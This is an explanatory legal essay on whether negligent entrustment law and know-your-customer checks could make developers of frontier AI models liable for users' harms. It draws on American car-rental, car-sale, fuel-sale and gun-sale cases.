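# Negligent entrustment and know-your-customer duties for access to frontier AI models

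## The entrustment rule, customer checks and how models are supplied

Negligent entrustment is a rule of American tort law, the law that lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Under the rule, someone who supplies a thing, or allows its use, is liable for the resulting harm if they had reason to think the recipient would use it dangerously. The classic example is lending a car to a drunk. In 2026, people suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a negligent entrustment claim over access to an AI model.

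Know-your-customer (KYC) duties come mainly from banking. They require a business to establish who a customer is and what the service is for, before and during the relationship. They matter to entrustment because the rule depends on what a supplier knew about the recipient, and customer checks are how a supplier finds out. A court could treat such checks as part of the care the law requires of a company that offers a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It could also hold that a company that made no checks lacked the knowledge the entrustment rule requires.

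Courts may have to settle this largely on their own. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls pre-release regulation of such models "anemic" and expects tort law to do most of the governing, mainly through negligence, until that changes.

### Negligence and other people's crimes

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damages (*Zachary Wilson v. Elizabeth Gurney et al*, Maine Supreme Judicial Court, 2026). The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care and fallen below the standard of care, which is the level of precaution the law expects. Courts use custom, statute and expert opinion to help determine that standard. The breach must have caused the injury, and the plaintiff must have suffered a loss that money can compensate. A judge usually decides whether a duty exists. In *Casebolt v. Cowan* (1992), the Colorado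 Supreme Court said the judge weighs the risk and likelihood of injury against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct, the burden of taking precautions and the consequences of placing that burden on the defendant.

A duty is harder to establish when someone other than the defendant did the harm. In the Maine case, an eighteen-year-old gave a house party that grew to as many as a hundred people, and an intruder she had already turned out once came back and shot a guest. The guest sued her and her mother and lost. The court explained that nobody has a general obligation to protect others from third parties, "even where one knows the third party is or could be dangerous". The guest tried to use two exceptions that the court recognised. The first covers special relationships, such as that between an innkeeper and a guest. The second covers defendants whose own acts created the danger, but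 only if they knew or had reason to know that the attacker was "peculiarly likely to commit intentional misconduct". The hostess did not know the intruder, or that he had a gun.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts also distinguishes between creating a risk and failing to prevent one. The Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under § 302, reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), conduct can be negligent because of what a third person will foreseeably do. The official comment adds that anyone who acts affirmatively owes others reasonable care against the resulting risks. So a person who watches a drunk stranger get into the stranger's own car has usually broken no duty, but a person who hands the stranger a set of keys has acted and so owes that care. Opening an account for a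 customer looks more like handing over the keys.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that AI developers already owe this general duty to everyone whom their activities foreseeably endanger. In their example, a company releases a powerful system without testing it for misuse or fitting reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant because of a third party's misuse only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, which helps plaintiffs because AI companies have themselves warned of misuse. But the paper also calls foreseeability pliable. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and the states could split over AI as they have over guns.

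### Sections 308, 390 and 19

The Restatement (Second) contains a general entrustment rule and a narrower one, and both appear in the Colorado opinion. Under § 308, a person who controls a thing or an activity is negligent in letting someone else use the thing or take part in the activity if he "knows or should know" that the other person intends to create, or probably will create, an unreasonable risk of harm to others.

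A person can control a vehicle without owning it. In *Rice v. Kanoza* (2012), the Ohio Court of Appeals considered a teenager who was the main user of his mother's Ford. A fifteen-year-old testified that he had watched her drink beer and then drive off in it. The court held that a person controls a vehicle if others may drive it with his permission and he has reason to believe that refusing permission would stop them. A company that runs a model on its own computers fits that description fairly well, since nobody can use the model without a working login.

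Section 390 applies the same idea to chattels, movable physical things such as cars and guns. It covers anyone who supplies a chattel, "directly or through a third person", to someone the supplier "knows or has reason to know" is likely, "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise", to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The supplier is liable for physical harm to the user and to anyone the supplier should have expected the use to endanger.

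Section 390 applies broadly to physical things. In *Barsness v. General Diesel & Equipment Co* (1986), the North Dakota Supreme Court applied it to a crane that a dealer had leased to a church for a building project. The church's superintendent, who had little experience with cranes, hung a workers' basket from it by a looped chain, and the basket fell from about thirty-five feet with a labourer inside. The lease required an experienced operator, but the dealer still had to face a trial. Because the dealer did not normally include that clause in its leases, a jury could infer that it had worried about this operator in particular. An AI developer's terms of use resemble that clause, but every customer gets them, so they would not support the same inference.

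The limit to chattels can still defeat a claim, however. The wounded guest in Maine also argued that the mother had negligently entrusted the house to her daughter, and the Maine Supreme Judicial Court refused in July 2026 to extend the rule to real property. A model on a company's servers is not a movable thing either, so a developer could cite this decision with some effect. But the guest had relied on § 390 alone, so the court confined its analysis to that section and left open how it would interpret "thing" or "activity" in § 308.

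Restatements also bind nobody until a court follows them. The North Dakota judges treated § 390 as an authoritative summary but declined to "adopt" it, reasoning that a court is not a legislature. According to the commentary *C. Elements Defined*, a South Carolina court refused to adopt either § 308 or § 390.

The rule normally applies at the moment of supply, but *Casebolt* adds a duty that can arise later. An employer lent a company car to a worker one evening, when nothing was wrong. The next day the worker had a beer at the building site and another at lunch, then moved to the bar with colleagues. The employer left, assuming that the worker would drive home. That evening the worker, driving drunk on the wrong side of the highway, died in a collision. The Colorado Supreme Court held that a supplier who learns of the danger after handing the thing over must take reasonable action to end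 the entrustment, if the supplier still has the legal right and the ability to do so. It sent the case back because the parties disputed how much the employer had known about the worker's drinking. Three justices dissented, and the chief justice wrote that responsibility lay with the man who drank and drove. This later duty may matter more than the original one for a company that can close an account within minutes.

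The Restatement (Third), in its volume on physical and emotional harm, states the rule far more generally. Under § 19, conduct may be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of the victim or someone else. The section requires no chattel, no continuing control and no particular suspicious person. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) quote § 19 from the 2005 final draft and read it together with § 34, which limits liability to harms arising from the risks that made the conduct careless, and § 37, which generally frees people from a duty of care only if their conduct created no risk of physical harm. They argue that the three sections together treat making a crime easier as ordinary negligence, and they think this misdescribes American law.

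They accept the basic entrustment case, in which a man gives his keys to someone he knows to be very drunk, but they object to extending it to everyone who enables a wrong. A federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertilizer manufacturer whose product terrorists had made into a bomb, and the Illinois Supreme Court refused to treat co-signing a car loan as entrusting the car. The wording of § 19 is therefore more generous to a plaintiff suing an AI developer, but the precedents under § 390 are firmer.

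### "Reason to know" and "should know"

Sections 308 and 390 of the Restatement (Second) also differ in what the supplier must know, and whether the supplier has a duty to screen customers depends on that difference. Under § 12, a person has "reason to know" a fact if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it, or would act as if it were true. "Should know" presupposes a duty to use reasonable diligence to find out.

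The Montana Supreme Court applied the "reason to know" test in *Knapton Ex Rel. E.K. v. Monk* (2015). A woman rented her house to a couple who kept several dogs of pit bull ancestry. In July 2011 one of the dogs bit a girl next door, and in October it bit her sister. The landlord inspected the house two or three times a month, but the family had no evidence that anyone had told her of the first bite, and the dogs had always been affectionate with her. The family argued that she should have known. The court replied that the rule for landlords requires only reason to know, and that she had no facts from which to infer that the dogs were vicious. Under the stricter "should have known" test, the family could at least have argued that a landlord with such tenants ought to ask the neighbours occasionally.

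If an AI company in the landlord's place is held to a "reason to know" test, it must act on information it already has, such as a letter from a frightened relative, but it need not screen customers before giving them access. Under a "should know" test, it may have to ask customers who they are and monitor what they do, because reasonable diligence would have revealed the danger.

The wording of § 390 adopts the milder test. The Kansas Supreme Court, in *Shirley v. Glass*, requires specific proof of "knowledge or reason to know". The Washington Supreme Court applied the same standard in *Mele v. Turner* (1986) to neighbours who had let an eighteen-year-old college student use their lawn mower. The student put his hand near the blade while it was running. The neighbours had no reason to expect that, and the law did not require them to question him before letting him use the mower.

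Courts distinguish "reason to know" from "should know" less carefully than the drafters did. The North Dakota Supreme Court quoted § 390 but let the jury decide whether the crane dealer "knew or should have known" of the operator's inexperience, and the Ohio Court of Appeals used the same words about cars. Neither opinion discusses a duty to inquire, so the wording is weak support for one. A plaintiff who wants the stricter "should have known" test can still cite entrustment cases for it.

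Because the milder test counts only the facts a company already has, a company can reduce its risk of liability by investigating less. Ramakrishnan argues that tort liability in general can similarly discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, and partly for that reason wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

### Checking customers

Customer screening and monitoring have four steps. The supplier identifies the customer, asks what the service is for, monitors how the customer uses it and responds to what it finds.

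Identification can range from a working email address to a passport scan, a company registration and a check against sanctions lists. It lets the supplier see who is asking for access and recognise the same person later. Without this ability to recognise users, the supplier may give access again to someone it has banned who signs up under a new address (re-supply).

Asking customers about their purpose is useful when the same request can be innocent or criminal. For example, a hospital's security contractor can have a legitimate need for working code that exploits a software flaw. But customers can lie, so their answers are of little use unless the supplier can check them, for instance with an employer.

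In account monitoring, software scans what users type and what the model returns, and staff review some of what the software selects. Most red flags, meaning facts that oblige a supplier to inquire before continuing, would come from this monitoring. It also changes the supplier's legal position more than any other step, because once a reviewer has read a conversation, the company knows the facts and the argument is no longer about what it should have known. A warning that only software has registered doesn't fit clearly into either category.

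A company can respond by questioning the user, limiting certain functions, closing the account or calling the police. The Colorado Supreme Court expected such "reasonable action" from a supplier who learns of a danger late. A company that identifies, questions and monitors its users but then does nothing has gathered much of the plaintiff's evidence.

### How a model reaches its users

The way a developer supplies its model affects how many of these steps it can take. Many people use a chat account. Businesses often use a programming interface (API), through which their own software sends text to the model and receives replies. Cloud companies also resell access to other firms' models alongside storage and computing. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them.

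| Route | What the developer can usually see | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Chat account | Sign-up and payment details, and the conversations | The account, at once, though the person may return under another name |
| API | The business customer and its traffic, but often not the individuals behind it | The customer's access key, which cuts off all of that customer's users together |
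| Cloud reseller | Whatever the contract allows; the reseller holds the customer's details and may keep the conversations to itself | Little directly; the developer depends on the reseller to suspend a customer |
| Open weights | Nothing about use on other people's machines | Nothing that someone has already downloaded |

Hosted access, where the model stays on the supplier's computers, suits § 308 better than § 390 because nothing movable changes hands and every use depends on the supplier's continuing permission. Knowledge is harder to establish with an API, because the developer may know a software company well but know nothing about a dangerous person among that company's users. The words "through a third person" in § 390 might cover this situation, as they did for the crane, where the church held the lease and its superintendent worked the controls. But the crane dealer knew who the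 operator would be. The comparison is weaker for a cloud reseller that chooses its own customers and tells the developer little about them.

Releasing open weights is the closest equivalent in the AI industry to handing over an object permanently, because anyone can copy and keep the file. The developer's loss of control afterwards is not in itself a defence. The Colorado Supreme Court located the supplier's negligence in the original act of supply, and relied on a Maryland decision about gifts, where the giver ordinarily keeps no power over the object. The difficulty with open weights is instead that the developer does not know who the recipients are. It may be quite sure that some of them are dangerous without knowing which, but § 308 and § 390 are both worded around a particular person whom the supplier had grounds to fear. A suit over open weights would therefore probably have to rest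 on § 19 or on the general duty of care.

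## Cars: lending, renting and selling to a dangerous driver

The law of negligent entrustment is most settled for cars, and California courts have dealt most directly with whether a supplier must investigate a driver. A plaintiff there must prove that the owner "knew, or should have known" that the driver was unfit. The courts have generally required owners to inquire only when a statute prescribes it or when they already have facts that suggest danger, although "should have known" seems to impose a broader duty.

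### Owners who lend

*McKenna v. Beesley* (2021), a California Court of Appeal case, involved a businessman who had a contractor working at his house in summer 2017. The contractor had arrived in his own vehicle and claimed about forty years' experience. According to the complaint, the contractor later ran a red light in a vehicle owned by the businessman's company and hit another car, which struck a pedestrian. He had no valid driving licence and, the pedestrian's lawyers said, three convictions for driving under the influence. The businessman had never asked about his licence or his record.

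The trial judge ended the case without a trial, because nothing had put the businessman on notice. The appeal court reversed, relying on section 14604 of California's Vehicle Code, which requires an owner to make "a reasonable effort or inquiry" to find out whether a driver has a valid licence, but not to contact the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). If an owner makes no such effort or inquiry and the driver turns out to be unlicensed, a jury may find that the owner had constructive knowledge of the driver's unfitness, meaning that the law treats the owner as having known about it, whether or not they actually did.

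A lender who does ask may get a false answer. Insurance Journal's *Vermont Court to Reconsider Case of Borrowed Keys in Fatal Car Crash* (2013) describes a man who gave a woman's car keys to someone who promised not to drive and said he only wanted to unload boxes from the trunk and listen to the radio. The recipient died in a crash, and his family sued the man who had given him the keys. The Vermont Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge or jury to decide whether the man had reasonably believed the promise. AI users make a similar promise when they accept a developer's terms of use, but a ticked box gives the developer less reason to believe it than a promise made in person.

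### Paying for a car, or selling one

A lender can ask for the car back, but a person who sells a car or pays for one usually keeps no control over it. The defendants in *Vince v. Wilson* (1989) argued that they were therefore not liable. Luella Wilson had paid for her grandnephew's car, which he crashed with Mark Vince as a passenger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue* reports that she provided $6,300, that her liability was $950,000, and that the grandnephew drove off a bridge after drinking and smoking marijuana.

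Wilson knew that her grandnephew had no licence, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and other drugs. She had told the dealer's salesman about the licence and the tests before the sale. On that evidence, the Vermont Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to let the jury decide the claim against Wilson, but should also have let it decide the claims against the dealer and the salesman. It sent the case back to the trial court. None of the three defendants had needed to investigate the grandnephew, because they allegedly knew the important facts already.

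Some courts had required the defendant to own the car or have the right to control it. An Illinois court excused a father who sold a car to a son with a known drinking problem and no licence, and a Missouri court excused a dealer who returned a repaired car to its obviously drunk owner. The Vermont judges rejected this requirement. They relied on the official comment to § 390 of the Restatement, which covers sellers and donors as well as lenders, and on a leading torts textbook's argument that handing a car to a dangerous driver creates the same risk whether or not ownership passes.

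A later Vermont case shows how specific the supplier's knowledge must be. In *Estate of Larrow v. Vincent*, a shop had sold a snowmobile to a woman it knew to be an alcoholic who had recently relapsed. The plaintiff did not allege that she was drunk when she bought it, and nobody had told the shop of any plans to drink. The trial judge held that the shop's knowledge fell "far short" of the Restatement's examples, such as lending a friend a car to drive to a dance, where the friend habitually gets drunk. Wilson, by contrast, knew that her grandnephew had repeatedly failed to show that he could drive.

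Sellers have also had less duty than lenders to find out such facts. In *Dodge Center v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Court of Appeal held that a car dealer had no duty to investigate whether a buyer was licensed, because no statute imposed one. But a dealer who already knows of a problem may be liable. The NewsLink Group (2026), which publishes a trade magazine for dealers, warns them that selling to an unlicensed driver is lawful in California but can still lead to an entrustment claim.

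### Fuel for a drunk driver

In July 2000 Brian Tarver staggered into a Tennessee convenience store smelling of beer and tried to buy more. The clerk refused because she thought he was drunk. He then paid three dollars for gasoline but could not work the pump. Two off-duty employees helped him, one by pressing the right button, and the clerk activated the pump from inside. Tarver drove off without headlights in the wrong lane and hit another car head-on 2.8 miles away, seriously injuring both people in it. An engineer who examined his fuel tank for the plaintiffs calculated that he had arrived at the store with only enough fuel to drive another 1.82 miles.

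In *West v. East Tennessee Pioneer Oil Co* (2005), the Tennessee Supreme Court allowed both an ordinary negligence claim and a negligent entrustment claim to go to trial. The store argued that it had no special relationship with Tarver, the drunk driver, requiring it to control him. The court replied that the plaintiffs were complaining about the employees' own conduct in helping a drunk driver drive when he otherwise could not have. Refusing him would have been a small burden, and the clerk had just refused to sell him beer. The court added that employees have no duty to physically restrain a drunk driver.

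On entrustment, the lower court had followed a 1955 Tennessee decision that a father was not liable for giving a car to his habitually drunk son. The 1955 court had worried that holding the father liable might also make a filling station operator liable for selling gas to such a person. Fifty years later, the Tennessee Supreme Court accepted that a filling station could be liable. It held that a supplier needs control over the thing only when supplying it, and that sellers count as suppliers.

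The court was less consistent about what the employee had to know. It described a duty not to sell gasoline to someone whom the employee "knows (or reasonably ought to know)" to be drunk and to be the driver, but then said that the employee "must know" both facts before a duty arises. The clerk testified that she knew Tarver was drunk but thought someone else was driving. One of the employees at the pump said she had smelled alcohol on Tarver but didn't realise how drunk he was until he was walking away. The court left a jury to decide what each employee had known. Knowledge could be similarly divided at an AI company, where one employee may read an alarming conversation and another may handle the user's request to reopen the account.

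New Mexico reached the same result in *Morris v. Giant Four Corners, Inc.* (2021). According to the plaintiff, a drunk man whose car had run out of fuel walked to a gas station, where the clerk first refused to sell him anything, then sold him a gallon of gasoline. He drove back, bought nine more gallons, and later crossed the centre line and killed another motorist. The New Mexico Supreme Court held that under § 308 and § 390 a vendor must not sell gasoline to a driver it knows or has reason to know is drunk. One dissenting opinion would have limited entrustment to bailments (temporary handovers such as loans), and the majority acknowledged that courts in Texas and Florida had refused to extend it to sales. An AI company that restores an account it closed for dangerous use is in a similar position to the clerk, because it already knows why it closed the account.

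### Rental companies and the licence check

Of all car suppliers, rental companies most resemble a company that opens AI accounts for the public, because their business is supplying cars to strangers. In *Osborn v. Hertz Corp* (1988), Dennis Ege rented a car from Hertz while sober and with a valid California licence. He later drove it into a tree while drunk, seriously injuring his date. He had two convictions for drunk driving, the more recent about seven years old, and the state had once suspended his licence for six months. His date argued that Hertz should have asked whether he had a record of drunk driving, had ever lost his licence, had ever been refused by an insurer or intended to drive drunk.

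The California Court of Appeal held that Hertz had no duty to ask any of this, mainly because the answers would not have been useful. Even if Ege had admitted to the convictions, Hertz would not have been negligent in renting to him, because he again held a valid licence. The state legislature had decided how long each offence should keep a driver off the road, weighing the danger against people's need to drive for a living. A rental ban based on old convictions would upset that balance and harm many responsible people whose jobs depended on rental cars. The court also saw no use in asking about his intentions, which it compared to asking Russian diplomats entering the country whether they were spies.

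The plaintiff also wanted to argue that Hertz knew some of its customers would drink and drive, and had deliberately chosen not to screen them out. The court did not allow this argument. It said that knowing some customers will inevitably misuse a product does not amount to intending injury; otherwise, suppliers of baseball bats and lawnmowers would be liable too. It added that Hertz did screen customers, by relying on their licences. AI developers also know that some of their users will do harm, and could cite this passage. But the passage concerns intentional wrongdoing, so it does not settle whether a company could be negligent because it knew that some customers would do harm.

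By the time of *Flores v. Enterprise* (2010), rental companies could check a customer's driving record electronically. Enterprise's customer had a valid licence and two convictions for driving under the influence, from August 2002 and May 2003. He looked down to adjust the stereo and hit and killed the plaintiffs' son. The parents produced evidence that other major rental companies were already checking records, and that Enterprise had considered doing the same but decided to do so only in New York. They said Enterprise had found the checks more expensive than paying for the accidents.

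The California Court of Appeal again found no duty to search, relying heavily on two statutes. Section 14608 of the Vehicle Code required a rental company to inspect the customer's licence and compare signatures. Under section 14604, this check counted as the "reasonable effort or inquiry" required of every owner, and no owner had to ask the DMV. The court inferred that the legislature had not wanted rental companies to search driving histories either. If a company complied with both sections and the customer did not appear impaired or otherwise unfit, then as a matter of law the company was not liable for negligent entrustment. The legislation therefore protected a rental company that had done the prescribed check, although it had exposed the businessman in *McKenna* to liability for asking nothing.

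The court also drew on a 2006 California Supreme Court decision about an insurer whose customer had rented a car on a suspended licence. That decision mentioned renters' privacy, delays at the counter and the load on the DMV's computers, and left it to the legislature to decide whether to require more. The legislature had not changed the law since, and the judges in *Flores* took that as approval. This is fairly weak evidence, since legislatures leave laws alone for many reasons. The express statement that owners need not ask the DMV is much stronger evidence.

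A federal court had taken a different view in 2005, in *Snyder v. Enterprise Rent-a-Car*, where a man with a suspended licence rented a car and killed the plaintiffs' daughter while driving drunk. The court held that a jury should decide whether a prudent company would have checked the licence electronically, partly because the evidence about industry practice conflicted. It also thought a jury could find that the company had knowingly accepted the losses from unlicensed drivers because checking would cost more. The state court disagreed because it thought the statutes had settled the question, so it never decided what the industry standard was. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would prefer the federal court's approach, and has a good argument for it where no statute specifies which customer checks are enough.

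### Renting through an app

California courts had accepted that a rental company is liable if it hands a car to a customer who is visibly drunk at the counter. Zipcar, the defendant in *Tavares v. Zipcar, Inc* (2026), had no counter. It verifies a member's licence when the member joins, and members then book by app and unlock a car with a card. One night in March 2020, a student who had been drinking at his own party booked a car for midnight. He only had to enter the date, the time and which car he wanted. He crashed into a tree less than ten minutes after setting off, and a passenger, Mauricio Tavares, suffered paraplegic injuries. The student testified that he would not have booked if Zipcar had had a way to check whether he seemed impaired.

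Tavares argued that a company with a duty not to rent to visibly drunk customers must have some way of noticing them. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in January 2026. It said that earlier decisions had treated companies as knowing about signs of drunkenness that customers displayed to their staff, but had not created a general duty to look for such signs. The court also relied on a California statute that exempts membership-based remote rentals from the licence inspection. It reasoned that by allowing rentals without any meeting, the legislature must also have meant to exempt these companies from assessing whether a renter appears drunk. That inference is a large step, because a company can check a licence months in advance but can judge sobriety only at the time of the rental.

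Tavares also said that Zipcar should have fitted its cars with technology to detect drunk drivers. The court found no such duty, noting that California law lists the circumstances in which rental companies may use electronic surveillance, and that monitoring for intoxication is not among them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1197 (Calderon)* describes the general rule that a company may not obtain or use information from such technology about a renter's use of the car, except in limited circumstances. *AB 1197* (2025), which became law in October 2025, added to these exceptions. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, they already covered cars reported stolen, cars more than 24 hours overdue and requests from law enforcement, and the bill added cars taken out of the country without permission and cars moved to an impound or tow yard. A rental company in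 California therefore has few lawful ways to discover that a customer is driving dangerously.

### The Graves Amendment

Many claims against rental companies once did not depend on what the company knew, because some states made car owners vicariously liable, meaning liable for a driver's wrong even when the owner was not at fault. California still makes an owner responsible for the negligence of anyone driving with permission, although at the time of *Flores* the law capped the owner's liability at $15,000 for one person's death or injury.

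Congress ended this liability for rental and leasing companies in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, 49 U.S.C. § 30106. A company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is not liable for a customer's driving merely because it owns the vehicle, provided that neither it nor an affiliate was negligent or guilty of criminal wrongdoing. The statute overrides contrary state laws. Tavares's claim against Zipcar as the car's owner failed for this reason, but the California Court of Appeal still had to consider whether Zipcar had been negligent.

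Negligent entrustment survives because it concerns the supplier's own fault. The Tennessee Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Ali v. Fisher* (2004), when it held that an owner who had carelessly entrusted a car was not also vicariously liable for the driver's negligence, and so did not owe all the damages. In a Massachusetts case described by Auto Rental News, a woman trying to turn off her turn signal ran a red light and hit a pedestrian. The state's highest court held that the Graves Amendment protected the dealership that owned the car. But it let the claim continue against the man who had given her control of the car, because a jury could find that he had been negligent.

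Courts have continued to read the amendment broadly. Duane Morris' *New York Court of Appeals Holds Graves Amendment Preempts State Primary Insurance* (2026) reports an April 2026 ruling that the amendment also overrides New York's primary insurance requirement for rental companies. As a result, someone injured by a rented car usually has to show wrongdoing by the rental company itself to get compensation from it beyond any available insurance.

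### When the supplier can watch

Suppliers have faced liability, or at least a trial, when they had seen or been told that a particular person was unfit at that time, such as a staggering customer or a grandnephew who kept failing his driving test. The businessman in *McKenna* faced a trial without such knowledge only because a statute required him to ask. Suppliers were not liable when the state had restored the licence of a driver with old convictions, when a buyer with a history of alcoholism was sober at the time, or when no employee could see that a customer was drunk.

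Some of the reasons for protecting rental companies apply poorly to a company that runs an AI model on its own computers. The questions in *Osborn* were useless because they concerned either offences the driver had already been punished for or intentions he would never admit. That reasoning still counts against asking new AI users whether they plan to commit a crime. But users sometimes reveal their plans in conversation with a model, and a company that reads about a planned attack has information that should change its decision to keep serving that user.

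An AI developer also receives every message and can refuse the next one based on what it has learned, whereas a rental company usually discovers a customer's dangerous driving after the crash. In this respect the developer is more like the gas station in *Morris*, which could have turned the driver away when he came back for nine more gallons.

The courts' deference to legislatures is harder for plaintiffs to overcome. No state licenses people to use a chatbot, so a developer cannot point to a valid licence as Hertz did. But without a statutory check, plaintiffs cannot use the argument that succeeded in *McKenna*, and a developer could say that any duty to investigate users should come from lawmakers. A developer that chose not to monitor conversations could add that Zipcar had no duty to install a detector. That comparison is imperfect, because California had expressly authorised rentals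 without a meeting and restricted surveillance inside the cars. Still, the car cases give a plaintiff much better support against a developer that ignored a warning than against one that never looked for warnings.

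## Guns: sellers, manufacturers and background checks

Negligent entrustment can apply to guns even though they are made to be dangerous and most lawsuits over them concern a deliberate crime. In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court traced the rule to an 1816 English decision. In that case, a man sent a young girl to fetch a loaded gun, and the plaintiff's son was accidentally shot as a result. American courts began applying the rule in the 1920s, after mass-produced cars arrived.

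Under the official comment to § 390 of the Restatement, a supplier may not assume safe use if it knows or has reason to know that the recipient has "a propensity or fixed purpose to misuse" the thing. A buyer's criminal plans are therefore one of the dangers a gun seller has to take into account, which weakens the argument that the criminal alone caused the harm.

Federal law requires licensed dealers to run a background check on buyers, and a 2005 federal statute bars most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns.

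### A rifle for a drunk customer

On 14 December 1987 Thomas Knapp drank, by his own account, a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer. He then drove to a K-Mart and bought a .22 rifle and a box of bullets. His handwriting on the required federal form was illegible, so the clerk filled in a second form and had him initial each answer and sign it. Knapp followed his ex-girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, from a bar, rammed the car she was in off the road and shot her at the base of the neck, leaving her permanently quadriplegic.

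The clerk testified that Knapp had not seemed drunk and that K-Mart had a policy against selling guns to drunk people. Knapp could not remember the sale. Kitchen's experts said that anyone who had drunk that much would have been visibly drunk. A jury awarded her $12,580,768, but the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in *K-Mart Corp. v. Kitchen* because no statute prohibited selling a gun to a drunk person.

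In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a seller could be liable under § 390 even without such a statute. Florida had criminal laws against selling guns to minors and people of unsound mind. The appeal court had treated those laws as ruling out a negligence claim, but the Supreme Court saw them as evidence that the state wanted to keep guns from dangerous people. It also cited § 288C of the Restatement, under which obeying a statute does not prevent a finding of negligence if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions.

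In 1988, the court had refused to hold a car dealer liable for selling to a driver who had just shown himself incompetent. It later explained that a Florida statute had expressly protected car sellers from liability once a genuine sale was complete, and that no similar statute protected gun sellers. The state's lower courts had also been applying the entrustment rule to guns for years. In one case, a shop had sold a gun to a woman who giggled, flirted with an employee and repeatedly aimed the gun at the clerk's head. Florida's version of the rule matters to AI because the Florida State University lawsuit against OpenAI relies on Florida law.

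Kitchen still needed a new trial to recover damages. The appeal court had ordered one because the trial judge wrongly told the jury that breaking K-Mart's own policy was evidence of negligence, and the Supreme Court left that order in place without reviewing the point. AI developers publish usage policies too, so a plaintiff in Florida who relies on a developer's breach of its own policy could face the same objection.

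K-Mart's liability depended heavily on how closely the clerk had dealt with Knapp. The Florida judges contrasted the case with one in Michigan, in which a customer took ammunition from a self-service shelf and the seller was not liable for the shooting that followed. The K-Mart clerk had to fetch the rifle and help with the paperwork, which gave him a chance to see Knapp's condition. A seller that automates its sales has fewer such chances, as Zipcar did when it rented cars through an app.

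### The federal shield for gun sellers

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, in 2005. The Act bars civil suits against manufacturers and sellers of guns, ammunition and their component parts when the harm results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of the product. It has six exceptions, one of which allows suits against a seller for negligent entrustment or negligence per se (negligence based on violating a safety statute).

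The Act defines negligent entrustment as supplying a gun or ammunition when the seller "knows, or reasonably should know," that the recipient is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical injury, and the recipient does use it that way. The definition of "seller" covers importers, licensed dealers and ammunition businesses but does not list manufacturers.

The Act creates no right to sue, so a plaintiff must also have a valid claim under state law. If the state applies the "reason to know" test, which demands less of sellers than the Act's "reasonably should know", the broader federal wording does not help the plaintiff.

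Another exception, known as the predicate exception, allows suits against manufacturers as well as sellers if they knowingly violated a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing of the product" and the violation caused the harm. The Act also permits some suits over defective products, but if firing the gun was a crime, it treats that crime as the only legal cause of the injury. That restriction does not apply to negligent entrustment.

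An AI developer cannot claim immunity under PLCAA, because the Act covers only guns, ammunition and their parts. The gun cases are therefore useful for AI mainly where judges applied ordinary tort law, as in *Kitchen*. A claim that failed only because of PLCAA might succeed against an AI company.

### A mother's warning

In June 2012 Janet Delana called Odessa Gun & Pawn, a shop in Missouri, and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her daughter, Colby Weathers. She told him that Weathers was severely mentally ill, had bought a gun at the shop a month earlier and had attempted suicide. She gave him her daughter's full name, date of birth and social security number, and said that Weathers would probably come back when her disability payment arrived.

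Two days later the manager sold Weathers a pistol and ammunition. He recognised her from the earlier purchase and thought she seemed a little nervous and in a hurry. Within an hour she had shot and killed her father. The state charged her with murder, and a court accepted her plea of not guilty by reason of mental disease and committed her to the Department of Mental Health.

Her mother sued the shop, its manager and one of its principals. The trial judge ended the case without a trial. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of Missouri reviewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the mother and held that PLCAA barred her ordinary negligence claim. The mother argued that no crime had taken place because her daughter was not guilty, but the court said that the Act requires criminal misuse, not a conviction.

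The Missouri Supreme Court unanimously allowed the entrustment claim to proceed and sent it back to the trial court. The trial judge had thought that Missouri did not allow such claims against sellers, and some lower courts had said the same about car sales because a buyer takes permanent ownership. The Supreme Court rejected those decisions. Like the Vermont court in *Vince*, it relied on the official comment to § 390, and it also cited a 1920 Missouri decision holding a shop liable for selling dangerous fireworks to two young children.

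### Does a background check protect the seller?

Weathers had passed the background check, and the shop's principal testified that he trained his employees never to refuse a buyer who passed. The Missouri judges described this evidence but still let the entrustment claim continue, so passing the check was not a complete defence. They did not discuss how much weight a jury should give it.

A background check screens for legal disqualifications. Federal law prohibits dealers from selling to several groups, including felons, drug users, people who have been committed to mental institutions and people under domestic restraining orders. A buyer may be in none of these groups and still be dangerous. The manager allegedly had direct information about Weathers that the check did not reveal, and the reasoning in *Kitchen* supports holding a seller responsible for such information even if it has obeyed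 every statute.

This is consistent with *Flores*, where the licence check would not have protected Enterprise if the customer had appeared unfit to drive. A required check may limit how far a supplier has to investigate, but the supplier still cannot ignore danger it knows about. A legislature can go further and make compliance a nearly complete defence, as Colorado's did for gun dealers in 2000.

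Delana's warning was unusually good. She identified her daughter precisely, described a recent suicide attempt and predicted another purchase, and the man who took her call also made the sale. The case would have been harder if she had given only a first name, or if a different employee had served her daughter. The court did not have to decide how carefully a seller must check a warning that could be mistaken or malicious.

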